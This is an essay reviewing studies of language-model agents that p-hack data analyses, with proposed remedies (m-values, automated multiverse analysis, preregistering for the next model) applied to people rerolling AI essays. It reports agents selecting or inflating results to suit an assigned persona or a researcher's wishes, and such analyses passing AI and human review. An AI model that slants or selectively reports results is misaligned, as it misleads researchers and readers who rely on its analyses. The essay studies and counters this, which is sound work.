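Accounts of the research conflict on how readily AI systems p-hack without being told to. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite Luo and colleagues (2025) and Asher and colleagues (2026) as showing that automated research systems p-hack often and without human direction. Miao and colleagues, by contrast, describe two recent studies of analyst agents as showing that explicit prompting can lead agents to inflate their estimates, but that a directional request alone has only a modest effect. Bertran and colleagues cite Asher and colleagues as showing that models can fit their conclusions to what a researcher seems to want.

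The strongest evidence is that agents will p-hack when told to. Under the most forceful persona prompt in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents were instructed to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by whatever means, and many did. Miao and colleagues' agents had no such instruction and still selected results that suited their persona, but each was assigned a starting belief. Neither experiment shows that an agent with no stated belief or goal would favour one conclusion.

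### What reviewers can detect

Most of the selected analyses looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%) in Miao and colleagues' experiment, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. Forty of the reports also went to three human reviewers each, all with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields, and at least two of the three passed the report in 31 cases. The human reviewers often disagreed, so an individual verdict is weak evidence. More importantly, the AI and human reviewers read a summary of the one reported analysis and did not see the other 99.

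Bertran and colleagues also used a language model to review the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs from the two personas told to search for support, and 21–23% of those from the other three. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the difference between personas but did not eliminate it.

Agents told to search aggressively probably break more rules than agents that only hold a belief, so the two experiments don't cleanly test summaries against transcripts. But a reviewer who has the transcript can at least see a search, and without it has to judge whether the result is defensible. A well-argued essay that a curator chose from fifty would easily pass a review of the result alone.

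### Running many analyses and reporting them all

A single analysis can mislead when the researcher could have chosen others, so one remedy is to run the others too. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. Researchers have rarely done it on a large scale because it takes so much work, but AI agents greatly reduce that work.

Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, which shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have reported. Suppose t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. Then

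m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀)

The m-value is based on hypothetical new analyses of the same data, whereas the p-value is based on hypothetical new data analyzed the same way. To estimate the m-value for the immigration question, researchers pooled the analyses that agents with positive, negative and neutral personas had tried, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. This cost about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added far more uncertainty than sampling the data did.

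Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by human teams in this distribution. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical draws. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Selective reporting may explain part of the difference, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and a result can look extreme because the comparison group lacks similar ones. The m-value also depends on which personas and models produced the comparison group, although a group built with an OpenAI model gave very similar rankings.

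A curator could use the same calculation. Suppose they keep an essay that argues strongly for moral realism, then draw 50 more from the same prompt without choosing among them. If two of the 50 argue for it at least as strongly, the essay has an m-value of about 0.08. A reader could use this value to judge how far the essay is from the model's usual output, but not whether that output is right.

Gao and Xiao found that repeated runs mostly rediscovered the same few choices, so they built a system in which one agent lists the choices an analyst could make, another rejects the invalid ones before seeing any results, and a program runs combinations of the rest. They applied it to ten published papers and produced 1,755 estimates. The system first reproduced every paper's main result. Across the papers, the share of alternative analyses that gave a significant effect in the published direction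 ranged from 0% to 78%. For one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition. The median cost was $56 a paper.

These percentages depend on which alternatives the agents proposed and judged valid. In three of the papers, the checking agent rejected the published analysis's main choice, a judgment a human expert might not have shared. The ten papers were also not a random sample. Thomas and colleagues object more generally that researchers are also free to choose which alternatives to run and report, so they can select a set of checks just as they can select a result. Reporting many runs protects readers only if researchers fix the set before seeing the answers.

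### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration works in an ordinary experiment because the data don't exist yet. But a researcher who uses a language model can secretly test prompts until one gives the desired answer, then preregister that prompt. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers settle their procedure using current models, then preregister it with a rule for which future models are eligible. Only the analysis run on the first eligible model released afterwards would count. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

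Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models from four companies on two tasks where they knew the truth, with 11 configurations that varied the wording, the sampling settings and the number of items per prompt. In one task, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews came before public chatbots, so the researchers took the correct share of AI reviews to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. They should have picked the later day about half the time.

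Small changes in prompt format could have large effects. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the 100 reviews as AI-written when given one review per prompt, but labelled 13 as AI-written when given ten per prompt. A researcher who wanted to report that AI was writing peer reviews could have chosen the second format and given an innocent reason, such as saving money.

Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as hacked if at least 3% of the reviews were classified as AI, or if the later day won at least 53% of the diary comparisons. They then checked whether the same configuration met the threshold on the next model with valid results. Hacks failed to carry over in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). In the preregistered test, they took seven configurations that had hacked the latest model and ran them on the next one released, Grok 4.20, where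 six failed.

Most of the 44 diary hacks would not have given a researcher a publishable result. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose a threshold of 53% so that they could detect small shifts, but with 100 comparisons, coin tossing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. Statistical significance would require 59%, which only two of the hacks reached. Both came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on fewer than 100 valid answers, for which significance requires an even higher percentage.

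Across all configurations tried on the diaries, 44 of the 184 valid results (24%) passed the threshold. A configuration that had passed on one model passed on the next 27% of the time, only slightly more often. Most of the diary hacks therefore look like chance fluctuations, which any fresh test would have exposed. On the reviews, 12% of all valid results passed, but 26% of the hacks passed again on the next model. Some of those configurations seem to have a bias that affects more than one model, and waiting for the next model gives less protection against that.

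Even if the researcher strategically preregistered the configuration with the most extreme result, or the one that had most often worked on past models, at least 60% of hacks failed under the protocol. The protocol also detected real differences in the diaries about as well as repeating the test on the same model did. Its protection depended on committing to one configuration beforehand, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations.

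### What this means for someone rerolling prose

None of these experiments tested a person choosing among passages of prose. Thomas and colleagues say they have not tested their protocol on free-form text, and Miao and colleagues did not study selection by people and agents working together, which they leave to future research. Rafael Harth's check of his own AI Dungeon interview comes closer, but it covers one person and two questions.

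The experiments support part of the argument about rerolling. They show that a model can give opposite answers to the same question, that each answer can look sound by itself, and that selection can favour a belief even when nobody has asked for a particular result. But in Miao and colleagues' experiment, agents with assigned personas did the selecting. A human curator may care more about the answer, or may be more willing to let an unwelcome essay change their mind. The experiments also provide little evidence about what people come to believe after selecting, which is the part of the comparison that matters most to someone who rerolls in order to think.

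Essays may also vary in different ways than analyses do. An agent's conclusion about trading volume depended almost entirely on one choice that a reader could name. An essay's conclusion may depend on its tone, its first example or the imagined author, and the alternatives to these are harder to list. However, a base model's essays probably vary more than these agents' analyses, which all came from tuned models.

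Curators can test their selection by drawing more essays from the original prompt, which is easier than waiting for a new model. By contrast, repeating a diary-labeling run at low temperature reveals little, because the model will usually give each diary the same label again.

A slanted prompt needs a different check. Someone who has spent an hour rewording the opening of an essay on moral realism may have a prompt that favours moral realism every time. They would need to try wordings they did not choose, perhaps from a friend who disagrees with them. Trying another model would also help, but less than it might seem, because different models are trained on many of the same texts and their agreement could come from those texts as easily as from the truth.
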